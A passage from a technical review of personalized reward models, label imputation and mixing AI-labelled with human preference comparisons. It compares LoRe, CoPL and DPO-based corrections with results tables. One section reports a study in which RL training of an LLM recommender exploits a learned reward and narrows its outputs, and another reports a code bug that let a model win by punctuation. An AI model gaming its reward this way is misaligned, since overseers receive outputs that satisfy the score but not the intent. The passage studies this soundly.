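The extended version of *QuMAB* (2025) describes a voting test that is closer to Jung and Lease's work. Zhang and colleagues hid some of the test labels, filled them in with predictions from the trained annotator models, and took a majority vote. With 40% hidden on AMER, filling in the labels raised accuracy from 0.81 to 0.88. Their models had access to the clips and to far more labels per item than Jung and Lease's factorization did. Without expert answers, Zhang and colleagues measured accuracy against the majority of people's labels, so a vote that shared the annotators' mistakes would still have counted as correct.

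None of these studies tried both designs on the same data. A direct comparison would train one classifier on one dataset in four ways: skipping missing labels, filling them all with hard labels beforehand, using soft targets for them during training, and adding hard labels only where confidence is high. Each version would need the same number of training updates, several random seeds and a separate score for contested items. Politeness would be the most informative dataset to start with, because filling in its labels before training did the most harm and it is far sparser than any dataset used to test SimLabel.

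## Reward models that factorize preferences without filling in labels

The experiments so far predicted missing labels and then used the predictions as data. Developers can also build matrix factorization into the model they want to train and fit it only to the real labels. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, did this for reward models. A standard reward model gives each response one score. LoRe, short for low-rank reward modeling, gives it $B$ scores and mixes them with weights that belong to one person:

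$$r_i(x,y)=w_i\cdot R(x,y)=\sum_{b=1}^{B}w_{ib}\,R_b(x,y).$$

Everyone shares the reward functions $R_1,\dots,R_B$, and only the weights $w_i$ are specific to person $i$. These weights are nonnegative and sum to one. The Bradley–Terry formula is the same as before, but the difference between the rewards of two responses now gives person $i$'s probability of choosing one over the other.

Suppose one shared function rewards brevity and another rewards detail. A short answer leads a long one by 2 points on brevity and trails it by 1 on detail. If Ana's weights are 0.8 and 0.2, the short answer leads by 1.4 for her, and she chooses it with 80% probability. Ben's weights are 0.2 and 0.8, so the short answer trails by 0.4 for him, and he chooses it with 40% probability.

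Training adjusts the shared functions and everyone's weights to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Only recorded choices contribute to the loss, as in masked training. Ordinary factorization would need a separate list of factors for every possible response. LoRe instead computes the scores from the text, so it can score responses that no one has judged. A pretrained reward model converts the prompt and response into 4,096 numbers, and a learned matrix converts those into $B$ scores.

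For a new person, LoRe keeps the shared functions fixed and fits only the weights. Suppose Ema's first choice is the short answer above. With weight $w$ on brevity and $1-w$ on detail, that answer leads by $2w-(1-w)=3w-1$, so the best fit is the most extreme one, $w=1$. If she next chooses an answer that trails by 1 on brevity and leads by 1 on detail, the best fit drops to about $w=0.54$. LoRe can fit two weights from a few choices, but a single choice can change them a lot.

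*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) comes closer to imputation. It factorizes the matrix of recorded choices, trains reward functions to reproduce the resulting factors, and then refines both together. The factors are only temporary targets, whereas imputed labels remain targets throughout training.

### Simulated users and real people

Bose and colleagues tested LoRe on people in the training data and on new people who supplied a few choices each. Each simulated user supplied 45 choices if in the training data and 9 if new. For Reddit summaries, 20 real annotators in the training data gave 100 choices each, and 20 new annotators gave 50 each. The PRISM participants, who had chatted with various language models, averaged fewer than four choices each.

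Bose and colleagues' PRISM result for LoRe is unreliable. In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026), Eldagla, Rane and colleagues found that LoRe's released code formatted each chosen response as plain text and each rejected one as a list, with brackets and quotation marks, so a model could pick the preferred response by its punctuation. Fixing this lowered accuracy in their replication from about 98% to about 59%, level with the pretrained reward model. They report tracing the higher published accuracy to this bug through private correspondence with Bose and colleagues.

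Two other teams have rerun LoRe: Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, and Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*. The table gives the percentage of choices predicted correctly, first for people in the training data and then for new people.

| People | Study | One model for everyone | LoRe |
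|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, very diverse | Bose and colleagues | 86.3 / 86.4 | 94.3 / 93.3 |
| Simulated, very diverse | Lee and colleagues | 90.3 / 90.5 | 89.4 / 88.6 |
| Reddit summaries, 100 choices each | Bose and colleagues | 60.0 / 60.0 | 65.0 / 66.2 |
| Reddit summaries, 100 choices each | Cai and colleagues | 67.8 / 67.8 | 68.1 / 68.6 |
| Reddit summaries, 100 choices each | Lee and colleagues | 59.9 / 59.0 | 61.6 / 61.0 |
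| PRISM | Bose and colleagues | 64.0 / 61.0 | 71.0 / 71.0 (formatting bug) |
| PRISM | Cai and colleagues | 64.3 / 64.2 | 63.0 / 63.1 |
| PRISM | Lee and colleagues | 60.0 / 60.2 | 60.4 / 59.7 |

On PRISM, neither rerun found a benefit from personal weights. On the Reddit summaries, LoRe was ahead in all three studies, though by less than a point in Cai and colleagues' rerun. In Bose and colleagues' results, its lead shrank from 5–6 points to 2–3 with 150 choices per person instead of 100.

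The simulated users suit LoRe unusually well because Bose and colleagues built each one as a weighted mix of ten existing reward models, which is the form LoRe assumes. They also paired each user's highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one. That probably explains why a single model predicts even "very diverse" users with 86% to 90% accuracy, but real people with only 59% to 68%.

Newer methods do somewhat better on real people. Cai and colleagues train the starting weights so that one small adjustment can fit them to a new person. With the same pretrained reward model as the baseline, this gained about half a point on PRISM and one point on the Reddit summaries. Two shared reward functions were slightly better than one on PRISM, but adding more didn't help.

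Lee and colleagues represent each person's preferences as a probability distribution and train less on pairs where the reward is uncertain. Their accuracy on PRISM was about two points higher than a single model's. When they switched back to the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss, accuracy fell to 58.2%, below the single model's 60.1%. The gain therefore depends on the new loss, and it is unclear how much of it comes from modeling each person's preferences.

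### How much of the gain is personal

A personalized reward model can beat a pretrained one simply by learning what the people in the dataset have in common. Eldagla and colleagues separate the two effects by splitting each person's weights into a shared part and a personal part:

$$w_i=\bar w+\delta_i .$$

This method is called reward basis decomposition. Penalties limit the size of both parts. Unlike in LoRe, weights can be negative, so a single function can represent both people who like formal answers and people who dislike them. After training, setting every $\delta_i$ to zero leaves one reward model for everyone, and any loss of accuracy measures how much the personal parts contributed.

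They tested it on 200 people from Community Alignment, with a median of 225 choices each. The full model was 3 points more accurate than the pretrained reward model. Removing the personal parts changed its accuracy by less than 0.1 point, so the gain came from the parts shared across people. The result was the same without the penalty on the personal parts, and when they looked only at people with at least 200 choices. On the same data, LoRe fitted 99.5% of its training choices but predicted only 61% of the held-out ones, 3 points below the pretrained model.

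Eldagla and colleagues kept the shared part fixed and fitted only the personal part for 60 new people. The pretrained model's accuracy for these people was 63.8%.

| Choices from each new person | Shared part only | With a fitted personal part |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66.6% | 65.4% |
| 10 | 66.6% | 65.5% |
| 25 | 66.6% | 66.3% |
| 50 | 66.6% | 66.1% |

Personal fitting never helped. The losses at 5 and 10 choices are about as large as their standard deviations, so they may be due to chance.

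The method can find personal preferences when they are strong. On simulated people with planted preferences, each person's own fitted direction predicted their choices 40 points better than another person's did. On PRISM and Community Alignment, the advantage was about zero. Eldagla and colleagues also planted opposite preferences for two groups in the PRISM data. With 15 choices per person, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%.

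Those planted preferences were probably much stronger than real ones. Each was half the size of a typical difference between two responses, whereas a single direction would hold only about 1/64 of that difference if it were spread evenly over all 4,096 dimensions. The test could therefore miss weaker preferences. It could also miss preferences that the pretrained model's 4,096 numbers don't capture, since that model was trained to give one score for everyone. Orlikowski and colleagues found large gains from identifying individual annotators, but they predicted ratings of texts and fine-tuned the language model itself.

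The shared part is also shared only within the dataset it was learned from. When learned from PRISM, it predicted 59.8% of the Community Alignment choices, fewer than the pretrained model's 63.6%. *PRISM-X* (2026) cites a similar contrast between populations, in which Reddit users reward informality and PRISM participants penalize it.

### Passing information through shared responses

People with similar tastes may have judged few of the same responses, or none. Choi, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *CoPL*, connect them through a graph that links each person to the responses that person chose or rejected. Every person $u$ and response $r$ starts with a list of 512 random numbers, $e_u$ or $e_r$. At each step, a person's list takes in information from the linked responses:

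$$m_u=W_0e_u+\sum_{r\text{ chosen}}\alpha_{ur}\big(W_1e_r+W_2(e_r\odot e_u)\big)+\sum_{r\text{ rejected}}\beta_{ur}\big(W_3e_r+W_4(e_r\odot e_u)\big).$$

The symbol $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry, and $\alpha_{ur}$ and $\beta_{ur}$ reduce the influence of people and responses with many links. CoPL applies a nonlinear function to $m_u$ to get the person's new list, and updates each response's list from the people linked to it. If Ana and Chloe share a response, and Chloe and Ben share another, information from Chloe reaches Ana in two steps and information from Ben reaches her in four, the number CoPL uses. It then scores a response for a person by the inner product of their lists, and training fits these scores to the real choices with the Bradley–Terry model.

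This graph model can score only responses already in the graph. CoPL therefore trains a language model as a reward model for new text and uses each person's list to select which of eight small sets of added weights to apply. It adds a new person without further training by averaging the lists of people who liked some of the same responses, giving more weight to those whose predicted choices better match the new person's real ones.

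Choi and colleagues tested CoPL only on simulated users. They divided 10,000 of them into two or four groups, each of which judges responses by a single quality, such as honesty or helpfulness. Members of a group never disagree, so one member's choices can replace another's without error.

They also trained the same reward model with and without filled-in choices, a comparison missing from the LoRe, PRISM and Community Alignment studies. For the filled-in version, the graph model labelled all 25,993 response pairs for every user seen in training. The table gives accuracy on new pairs, again with users seen in training first and new users second where both figures are available.

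| Groups | Choices per user | One model for everyone | CoPL, real choices | CoPL, filled-in choices | One model per true group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 61.8 / 62.8 | 63.8 / 63.9 | 62.8 | 64.5 / 64.7 |
| 4 | 16 | 56.2 / 55.7 | 62.6 / 61.6 | 62.3 | 61.5 / 61.3 |

Filling in the missing choices lowered accuracy by 1.0 point with two groups and 0.3 points with four. Each figure averages three runs, and the 0.3-point drop is within the noise. The graph model imputed choices well, with 85% and 90% accuracy on hidden ones, but Choi and colleagues attribute the drop in accuracy to its remaining errors.

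Imputation had little chance to help in this test. The reward model already received each user's list from the graph model, so the predicted choices added little information about that user. CoPL also had hardly any room to improve, because it was already within a point of the models trained on complete, correct labels for each group (last column), or ahead of them. The main difficulty was judging new text, and filling in choices for old text does little to help with that.

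Imputation errors did much more harm when each user had a separate model. Choi and colleagues trained separate models for ten users per group, each on only that user's predicted choices. Accuracy was 58.1% with two groups and 55.3% with four, 6 points below the group models trained on correct labels. Nobody has yet compared these reward models with and without imputation on real people's choices.

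### When predicted preferences become the reward

An imputer can capture individual tastes, and a model trained on its scores can still learn mostly what everyone likes. Li, Dong and colleagues (2026) showed this with product recommendations in *What Gets Hacked in a Collaborative Reward for LLM Recommenders*. They trained a small language model to predict each Amazon user's next product from earlier ones, then trained it further with reinforcement learning. The language model proposed 16 products per user, a collaborative-filtering model scored them, and training made the language model more likely to propose the products with above-average scores.

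The table shows how many different products were the top recommendation for at least one user, among 15,750 users for beauty products and 19,679 for sports products. The hit rate is the share of users whose actual next product was among their top ten recommendations.

| Reward used in training | Beauty: different top products | Beauty: hit rate | Sports: different top products | Sports: hit rate |
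|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 1,317 | 8.5% | 840 | 4.7% |
| Random numbers | 1,313 | 8.5% | 840 | 4.8% |
| Full predicted score | 837 | 8.4% | 169 | 4.2% |
| Product's average score only | 32 | 3.2% | 15 | 3.1% |
| Score minus the product's average | 1,830 | 8.1% | 699 | 4.3% |
| The same, rescaled for each product | 1,915 | 8.2% | 1,652 | 4.6% |

Training on the predicted scores sharply narrowed the range of products recommended. The scorer alone didn't cause this, because ranking products directly by its scores gave 3,407 different top products for beauty and 1,356 for sports. Reinforcement learning alone didn't cause it either, since random rewards changed almost nothing. The overall hit rate for beauty products barely changed, so a developer who checked only accuracy could have missed the narrowing. For users whose next product was moderately popular,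 the hit rate fell from 3.5% to 3.2% for beauty and from 1.2% to 0.5% for sports.

Li and colleagues split each score into the product's average over all users and the current user's deviation from it:

$$r(u,i)=m(i)+\varepsilon(u,i).$$

A product with a high average earns a good reward for almost everyone. Comparing the 16 proposals for one user removes that user's tendency to get high scores, but it leaves the differences between products' averages. Training then pushes the language model towards the same products across users, while individual users' deviations from those averages push it in different directions and may partly cancel out.

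Subtracting the average removed much of this pressure, and recommendations became more varied as Li and colleagues subtracted more of it. Dividing by how much each product's score varies between users helped further. Both changes had drawbacks in some cases. For beauty products, subtracting the average lowered the hit rate by 0.3 points.

Filled-in annotations can be split the same way, into an item's average label and one annotator's deviation from it. Even if an imputer ranks items differently for different annotators, a model trained on its labels may therefore treat those annotators much alike. Only testing the trained model would reveal this. The risk is probably greater in reinforcement learning, which repeatedly adjusts the model to get higher scores, than in ordinary training on a fixed set of labels.

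Subtracting the average is the right correction only if the personal part is accurate and is what the developer wants. On PRISM and Community Alignment, doing so would have removed the only part of the reward that Eldagla and colleagues found useful.

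## Experiments that add AI-labelled comparisons to human ones

When developers have too few human comparisons to train a language model, they usually have another model choose between the two responses in the remaining pairs. This is probably the most common form of imputation in language-model training. It differs from predicting what Chloe would say because the model uses information from outside the table of labels and usually gives only one label per pair. That label is then used for every annotator, which fills a whole row of the annotation matrix with the same value.

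An AI labeller that gives one answer per pair will disagree with some people whenever people disagree with each other. If 60% of people prefer one response and 40% prefer the other, any single answer disagrees with at least 40% of them. A labeller that agrees with people on 80% of pairs may therefore be wrong on fewer than 20% of them.

Real mistakes in AI labels tend to follow patterns, though, and adding more AI labels does not average these patterns out. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026) cite evidence in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* that AI judges favour longer answers, answers shown first and answers from models like themselves.

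### Direct preference optimization

Most of the experiments below use direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023 as a way to skip the reward model. DPO keeps a fixed copy of the language model, called the reference model, and compares the model in training with it. For a prompt $x$ and responses $y_1$ and $y_2$, it computes the margin

$$m=\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y_2\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}\right],$$

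where $\pi$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ are the probabilities that the two models give to a response. The margin replaces the difference in reward in the Bradley–Terry formula, which then gives the chance that a person prefers $y_1$. Training adjusts the language model itself to make the recorded choices probable. Suppose training doubles the probability of $y_1$ and halves that of $y_2$. The bracket is then $\ln 4$, or 1.39, and with $\beta=0.1$ the predicted chance is only 53%. A small $\beta$ therefore lets the model move a long way from the reference model before its predictions match people's choices.

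### Subtracting the AI's bias from the loss

Xia and colleagues' debiased DPO uses $N$ pairs with AI labels and $n$ pairs with both a human and an AI label. Write $\ell_i(z_i)$ for the DPO loss on pair $i$ with the human's choice and $\ell_i(\hat z_i)$ for the loss with the AI's choice. The method minimizes

$$L=\frac1N\sum_{\text{AI pairs}}\ell_i(\hat z_i)-\frac1n\sum_{\text{human pairs}}w_i\big[\ell_i(\hat z_i)-\ell_i(z_i)\big].$$

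The first average is the ordinary training loss on AI labels. The second is how much the loss on the human-labelled pairs changes when AI labels replace the human ones, and the method subtracts this change. If every weight $w_i$ is 1, the full loss is the prediction-powered loss from the theory section, with $\lambda=1$.

Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *DeDPO*, apply the same idea to diffusion models, which generate images. They show that the corrected loss is equivalent to ordinary training with altered targets. Code a choice of the first image as 0 and of the second as 1. A pair with only an AI label $\hat z$ keeps that label as its target, and a pair with a human label $z$ gets the target

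$$\hat z+\frac{n+N}{n}(z-\hat z).$$

Pham and colleagues use 1,250 human and 3,750 AI labels, so the fraction is 5,000/1,250, or 4. The target is 4 if the AI chose the first image and the person chose the second, and −3 in the opposite case. The correction deliberately goes outside the range of possible labels, because for each human-labelled pair there are three others on which nobody checked the AI.

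In ordinary DPO, the push towards the preferred response weakens as the model learns the choice. With a target of 4, the push continues however well the model has learned it, because no predicted probability can exceed 1. The same happens in Xia and colleagues' version, where each disagreement adds a loss term that falls linearly as the margin for the human's choice grows. A model flexible enough to memorize the disagreements could therefore lower its loss without limit. The loss is unbiased for any fixed model, but that does not guarantee a sensible minimum. In practice, short training and the influence of similar AI-labelled pairs limit how far the model moves in this direction.

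The weights $w_i$ deal with another problem. People may have compared responses from an older model, while the AI labels responses from the current one. Xia and colleagues weight each human-labelled pair by how much more likely the current source is to produce those two responses:

$$w=\frac{\pi_{\text{AI}}(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{Hum}}(y_1\mid x)}\cdot\frac{\pi_{\text{AI}}(y_2\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{Hum}}(y_2\mid x)}.$$

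Here $\pi_{\text{AI}}$ and $\pi_{\text{Hum}}$ are the models that wrote the AI-labelled and the human-labelled responses. If the current model is twice as likely to write the first response as the model that wrote it, and three times as likely to write the second, the pair counts six times. These ratios can become extreme for long texts, since giving each of 100 words a 5% higher probability makes the whole response about 130 times as likely. Xia and colleagues picked the human-labelled pairs at random from the same pool as the others, so the correct weights were all 1 and the tests of debiased DPO do not show how well the weights work.

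Xia and colleagues also prove a bound on how far the trained model falls short of the best possible one. The bound depends on the human labels through a term proportional to $\sqrt{\nu/n}$, where $\nu$ is the rate at which the AI disagrees with people and $n$ is the number of human labels. If the AI disagrees on 10% of pairs instead of 40%, the same guarantee therefore requires a quarter as many human labels.

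### Who supplied the "human" labels

Each experiment treats one set of labels as the truth. These are better called "reference labels" than "human labels", because they did not always come from people.

Xia and colleagues tested debiased DPO on summaries and dialogue with choices that people had made for existing datasets. For film reviews, where the goal was positive sentiment, GPT-4o-mini made the reference choices. In a further dialogue test, the language model Qwen3-30B replaced the human labellers, and the smaller Qwen3-1.7B was the AI labeller. A later summarization test used gpt-oss-20b in the human role and Qwen3-30B, which had filled that role in the dialogue test, as the low-quality AI labeller.

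Pham and colleagues used people's choices between images. Frankel and colleagues, whose ABC-Align method sets the weights on real and AI labels during training, used two preference datasets, UltraFeedback and Skywork. They describe their reference labels as human, but UltraFeedback's ratings came from GPT-4, so a test on it measures how well a method recovers GPT-4's judgements. They do not say who made the choices in Skywork. They also ran a test on school mathematics, using an automatic check of the answer as the trusted signal.

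Many of the AI labels were simulated too. In their main tests, Xia and colleagues made them by reversing 40% of the reference labels at random, and Frankel and colleagues reversed between 5% and 20%. Pham and colleagues mostly used the choices of Qwen2.5-VL, a model that takes images as input.

### What the corrected methods gained

In the table, Xia and colleagues' results are win rates in per cent, against the starting model for film reviews and against the dataset's own responses for the other tasks. Pham and colleagues report PickScore, an automatic rating from a model trained on people's choices between images. Frankel and colleagues report the percentage of choices predicted correctly. SD1.5 and SDXL are image generators, and FiFA and HPDv2 are datasets of image pairs. A dash means the study gives no figure.

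| Study | Task | Source of reference labels | Reference / AI labels | Reference labels only | Plain mixture | Corrected | Reference labels for every pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xia and colleagues | Film reviews | GPT-4o-mini | 20% / 80% | – | 83.9 | 93.3 | 96.1 |
| Xia and colleagues | Summaries | people | 20% / 80% | – | 65.0 | 78.8 | 80.4 |
| Xia and colleagues | Dialogue | people | 20% / 80% | – | 55.3 | 67.1 | 68.0 |
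| Xia and colleagues | Dialogue, AI labels from Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-30B | 20% / 80% | – | 72.3 | 79.1 | 83.7 |
| Pham and colleagues | SD1.5 on FiFA | people | 1,250 / 3,750 | 21.76 | 21.71 | 21.91 | 21.88 |
| Pham and colleagues | SDXL on FiFA | people | 1,250 / 3,750 | 22.57 | 22.61 | 22.83 | 22.84 |
| Pham and colleagues | SD1.5 on HPDv2 | people | 1,250 / 3,750 | 21.61 | 21.69 | 21.66 | 21.61 |
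| Pham and colleagues | SDXL on HPDv2 | people | 1,250 / 3,750 | 22.48 | 22.52 | 22.55 | 22.53 |
| Frankel and colleagues | Reward model trained on Skywork, tested on a separate human-preference benchmark | not stated | about 3,900 / 74,100 | 56.9 | 59.8 | 65.0 | – |
| Frankel and colleagues | DPO on UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | about 2,900 / 55,100 | 64 | 67 | 72 | – |

The table has no column for AI labels alone because none of these studies gives a figure for it. The corrected method beat the plain mixture in nine of the ten rows. Plain mixing was not usually harmful, however, and it beat training on reference labels alone in five of the six rows that include that comparison.

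None of the three studies used human judges to evaluate the finished models. GPT-4o-mini judged the summaries and the first dialogue test. Qwen3-30B, which had supplied the reference labels, judged the second dialogue test.

### The missing comparison

Xia and colleagues never trained on the 20% of reference labels alone, so their results cannot show that the AI labels helped. The AI labels may not have helped much. A label that is right 60% of the time is wrong 40% of the time, which leaves a net signal of 0.2. Its value as evidence grows with the square of that signal, so early in training it is worth about 0.04 of a correct label. Four AI labels for each reference label then add the equivalent of only 16% more reference labels, even if a method uses them perfectly.

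Debiased DPO does not make the best use of the AI labels, because it gives the correction its full weight. At full weight, an imputer that agrees with the real labels less than about 75% of the time adds more noise than it removes. This threshold comes from the earlier arithmetic for averages and holds roughly for the first steps of DPO. The randomly reversed labels agreed with the reference labels on 60% of pairs, and Qwen3-1.7B agreed with Qwen3-30B on 62%. Both rates are below the threshold, so the 20% of reference labels might have done just as well without any AI labels.

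Random reversals also make the plain mixture look weak for a reason unrelated to bias. If everyone prefers the same response, 68% of the labels in the mixture still support it (all of the reference labels and 60% of the rest). The mixture therefore pushes the model in the right direction at about a third of full strength, whereas the corrected loss restores full strength on average. A smaller $\beta$ or longer training might have closed part of the gap, but Xia and colleagues used default settings throughout. A judge that favours long answers would instead push the model the wrong way on some pairs, which random reversals do not test.

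In another of Xia and colleagues' methods, giving extra weight to the reference labels helped at least as much as the correction did, which suggests that those labels were valuable. This method drops the Bradley–Terry model and directly estimates how often people would prefer the trained model's responses to the reference model's. In the summarization test with gpt-oss-20b standing in for the human, the correction raised the win rate from 77.6% to 79.0%, and the extra weight raised it further, to 82.4%. With Qwen3-1.7B in that role, the correction raised the win rate from 66.2% to 71.7%, and the extra weight raised it to 77.6%.

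### Image models and labels no better than chance

Pham and colleagues trained SD1.5 on the 1,250 human labels alone from the FiFA data, which gave a PickScore of 21.76. They also tried adding AI labels made by randomly reversing 20% of the human ones. The plain mixture then scored 21.49 and the corrected method 21.72, both lower than human labels alone.

Labels from Qwen2.5-VL, which also agreed with people about 80% of the time, worked much better, with a corrected score of 21.91, even though Pham and colleagues found that Qwen's mistakes follow patterns instead of falling at random. This may be because Qwen errs mostly on close pairs, where either choice does little harm, while random reversals also affect clear ones.

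Better labels cannot fully explain the gain. CLIP, an older model that matches images with text, agreed with people on only about half of the pairs, which is chance level. Yet the corrected method scored 21.90 with CLIP's labels, almost the same as with Qwen's. Something else about the corrected loss must have raised the score on SD1.5, perhaps its push that never weakens. The SDXL results are closer to what one would expect if better labels gave better scores. On FiFA, the corrected method scored 22.57 with CLIP's labels, the same as with human labels alone, and 22.83 with Qwen's.

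The HPDv2 results are weak evidence about AI labels. With SD1.5, quadrupling the *human* labels left the score at 21.61, so extra labels of any kind were of little use. The methods' scores there differ by a few hundredths of a point. Scores had a standard deviation of about 0.01 across 15 test runs with different random seeds, but these runs appear to have repeated only the image generation, not the training.

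Pham and colleagues also had Gemini 2.5 Flash compare SDXL images for 200 prompts. It preferred the corrected model's images in about 57% of cases and those of the model trained on human labels for every pair in about 30%, although the two models had nearly identical PickScores. Because correct labels for a quarter of the pairs contain less information than correct labels for all of them, a lead this large suggests that the correction changed the images in some way unrelated to label accuracy.

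Adding more AI labels gives the clearest evidence against plain mixing. Pham and colleagues kept about 1,200 human labels and increased the AI labels from roughly 3,000 to 98,000. The mixture's score rose to 21.82 with 8,000 AI labels, then fell to 21.69 with 98,000, when human labels made up about 1% of the data. The corrected score did not fall, but it stayed between 21.89 and 21.96, so the extra 95,000 labels raised it little. This is what one would expect if the number of human labels limits what an unbiased method can achieve.

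### When the best mixture is nearly all AI labels

In the theory behind ABC-Align, human labels get weight $a$ and AI labels on other items get weight $b$. Unbiased methods fix $a$ at 1. Frankel and colleagues simulated preferences to see which weights work best. A formula with 20 random coefficients determined which of two items was better. The training data contained 50 slightly noisy "human" labels and 5,000 AI labels.

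With an unbiased AI labeller, the best weights were close to $a=0$ and $b=1$, which means ignoring the human labels. Shifting the coefficients of the labeller's formula in a random direction made it biased. With a shift of 0.5, the best weights mixed human and AI labels, still with $a$ below 1. In both cases, the weights ABC-Align chose automatically were close to the best ones. For shifts up to 0.4, ABC-Align was about as accurate as training on AI labels alone and more accurate than training on human labels alone or using unbiased methods. Its accuracy declined gradually as the shift grew. Most of the gain came on pairs whose items were nearly equal in quality.

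The simulated bias is mild. The vector of 20 coefficients is typically about 4.5 long, so a shift of 0.5 turns it by roughly 6 degrees and the largest shift, of 1, turns it by roughly 13 degrees. Even the most biased labeller would choose the better item in about 93% of pairs. Real AI labellers in these studies agreed with the reference labels far less often.

Frankel and colleagues then trained reward models on Skywork, using labels from four other reward models in place of randomly reversed labels. About 3,900 pairs, or 5%, kept their reference labels. The table gives accuracy on held-out pairs. "Unbiased correction" is Shoham and colleagues' method from the section on theory.

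| AI labeller | Agreement with reference labels | Reference labels only | Plain mixture | Unbiased correction | ABC-Align |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 82% | 66% | 71% | 72% | 76% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 74% | 66% | 68% | 71% | 78% |
| GPT-2-large | 66% | 66% | 64% | 70% | 73% |
| Untrained scoring layer | 50% | 66% | 55% | 66% | 71% |

Plain mixing helped with the two better labellers and hurt with the two worse ones. The extra labels began to help somewhere between 66% and 74% agreement.

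In the first row, the agreement figure is also the labeller's own accuracy as a reward model on the held-out pairs. The labeller's 82% was higher than the accuracy of any model trained with its labels, so a developer would have done better to use the labeller itself. In the second row, however, ABC-Align beat its labeller by four points.

The last row is harder to explain. Labels from an untrained scoring layer contain no information about people's preferences, so in theory the best weights should rely on the reference labels. ABC-Align should then score about 66%, like the unbiased correction, but it scored 71%. The useless labels may have reduced overfitting, or results may vary by several points between training runs. The paper's table has no error ranges, but ABC-Align did better with the 74% labeller than with the 82% one, which may be a sign of such variation.

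Another test used fixed weights that add up to 1, with 5% reference labels and a tenth of the AI labels reversed. Accuracy rose almost steadily as weight moved to the AI labels, and peaked at about 69% when they had four fifths of the weight. The best unbiased setting reached 67%, and ABC-Align's automatic weights reached 68%. This supports the case for accepting some bias. But ABC-Align reached 77% in the main comparison, which was a harder setting with 1% reference labels and a fifth of the AI labels reversed. Frankel and colleagues describe both results as accuracy on held-out pairs and do not explain the difference, so the ranking of methods is more trustworthy than the size of the gains.

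On UltraFeedback, ABC-Align reached 72% with about 2,900 reference labels, while DPO on reference labels alone reached 68% with about 17,400. The reference labels in this experiment came from GPT-4 rather than from human annotators.

### What a correction towards the average leaves open

All these corrections aim to match the average of the human reference labels. How well they represent people who disagree with the majority depends largely on whether the developer kept individual choices. Suppose 60% of people prefer response A, 40% prefer B, and the AI always picks A. If the human labels are majority votes, the AI agrees with all of them, so the correction changes nothing. If each label is one person's choice, the AI disagrees with 40% of them, and the correction restores the 60/40 split in the loss.

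Even then, the trained model hardly ever writes B. For a 60% preference, DPO's best margin is $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or 0.41. With $\beta=0.1$, the model reaches that margin only when the odds of A over B have grown by a factor of

$$\left(\frac{0.6}{0.4}\right)^{1/0.1}\approx 58 .$$

If the reference model was equally likely to write either response, the fully trained model writes A 58 times as often as B. Its output therefore barely reflects the minority's votes, even though the loss includes them.

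A correction can also miss errors that cancel between groups. Suppose half of the annotators choose the more detailed answer 80% of the time and the other half choose it 20% of the time. An AI that chooses it half the time matches the overall average, so the correction would be zero even though the AI is off by 30 percentage points for each group. Xia and colleagues' weights do not help, because they adjust for which responses people saw but not for who the annotators were. Separate corrections for each group would be noisier. If a group supplies 125 of 1,250 labels, the estimate of how often it prefers detailed answers has a standard error of about 4.5 percentage points, compared with 1.4 for the whole sample.

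The three studies score their models against one label per pair or with an automatic judge, so they do not measure any of this. Frankel and colleagues report separate simulation results for easy and hard pairs, but not for different groups of people. Shoham and colleagues' correction did better than plain mixing on data in which the AI labeller fails on a subgroup of items. A model can often recognize such items from the input, but it cannot tell from two responses to a prompt who will judge them.

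Community Alignment would allow a direct test, because it contains several people's choices on the same prompts. Researchers could train one model on a few of those choices and another on the same choices plus AI labels, then compare how well each predicts the held-out choices of people in the minority on a prompt.
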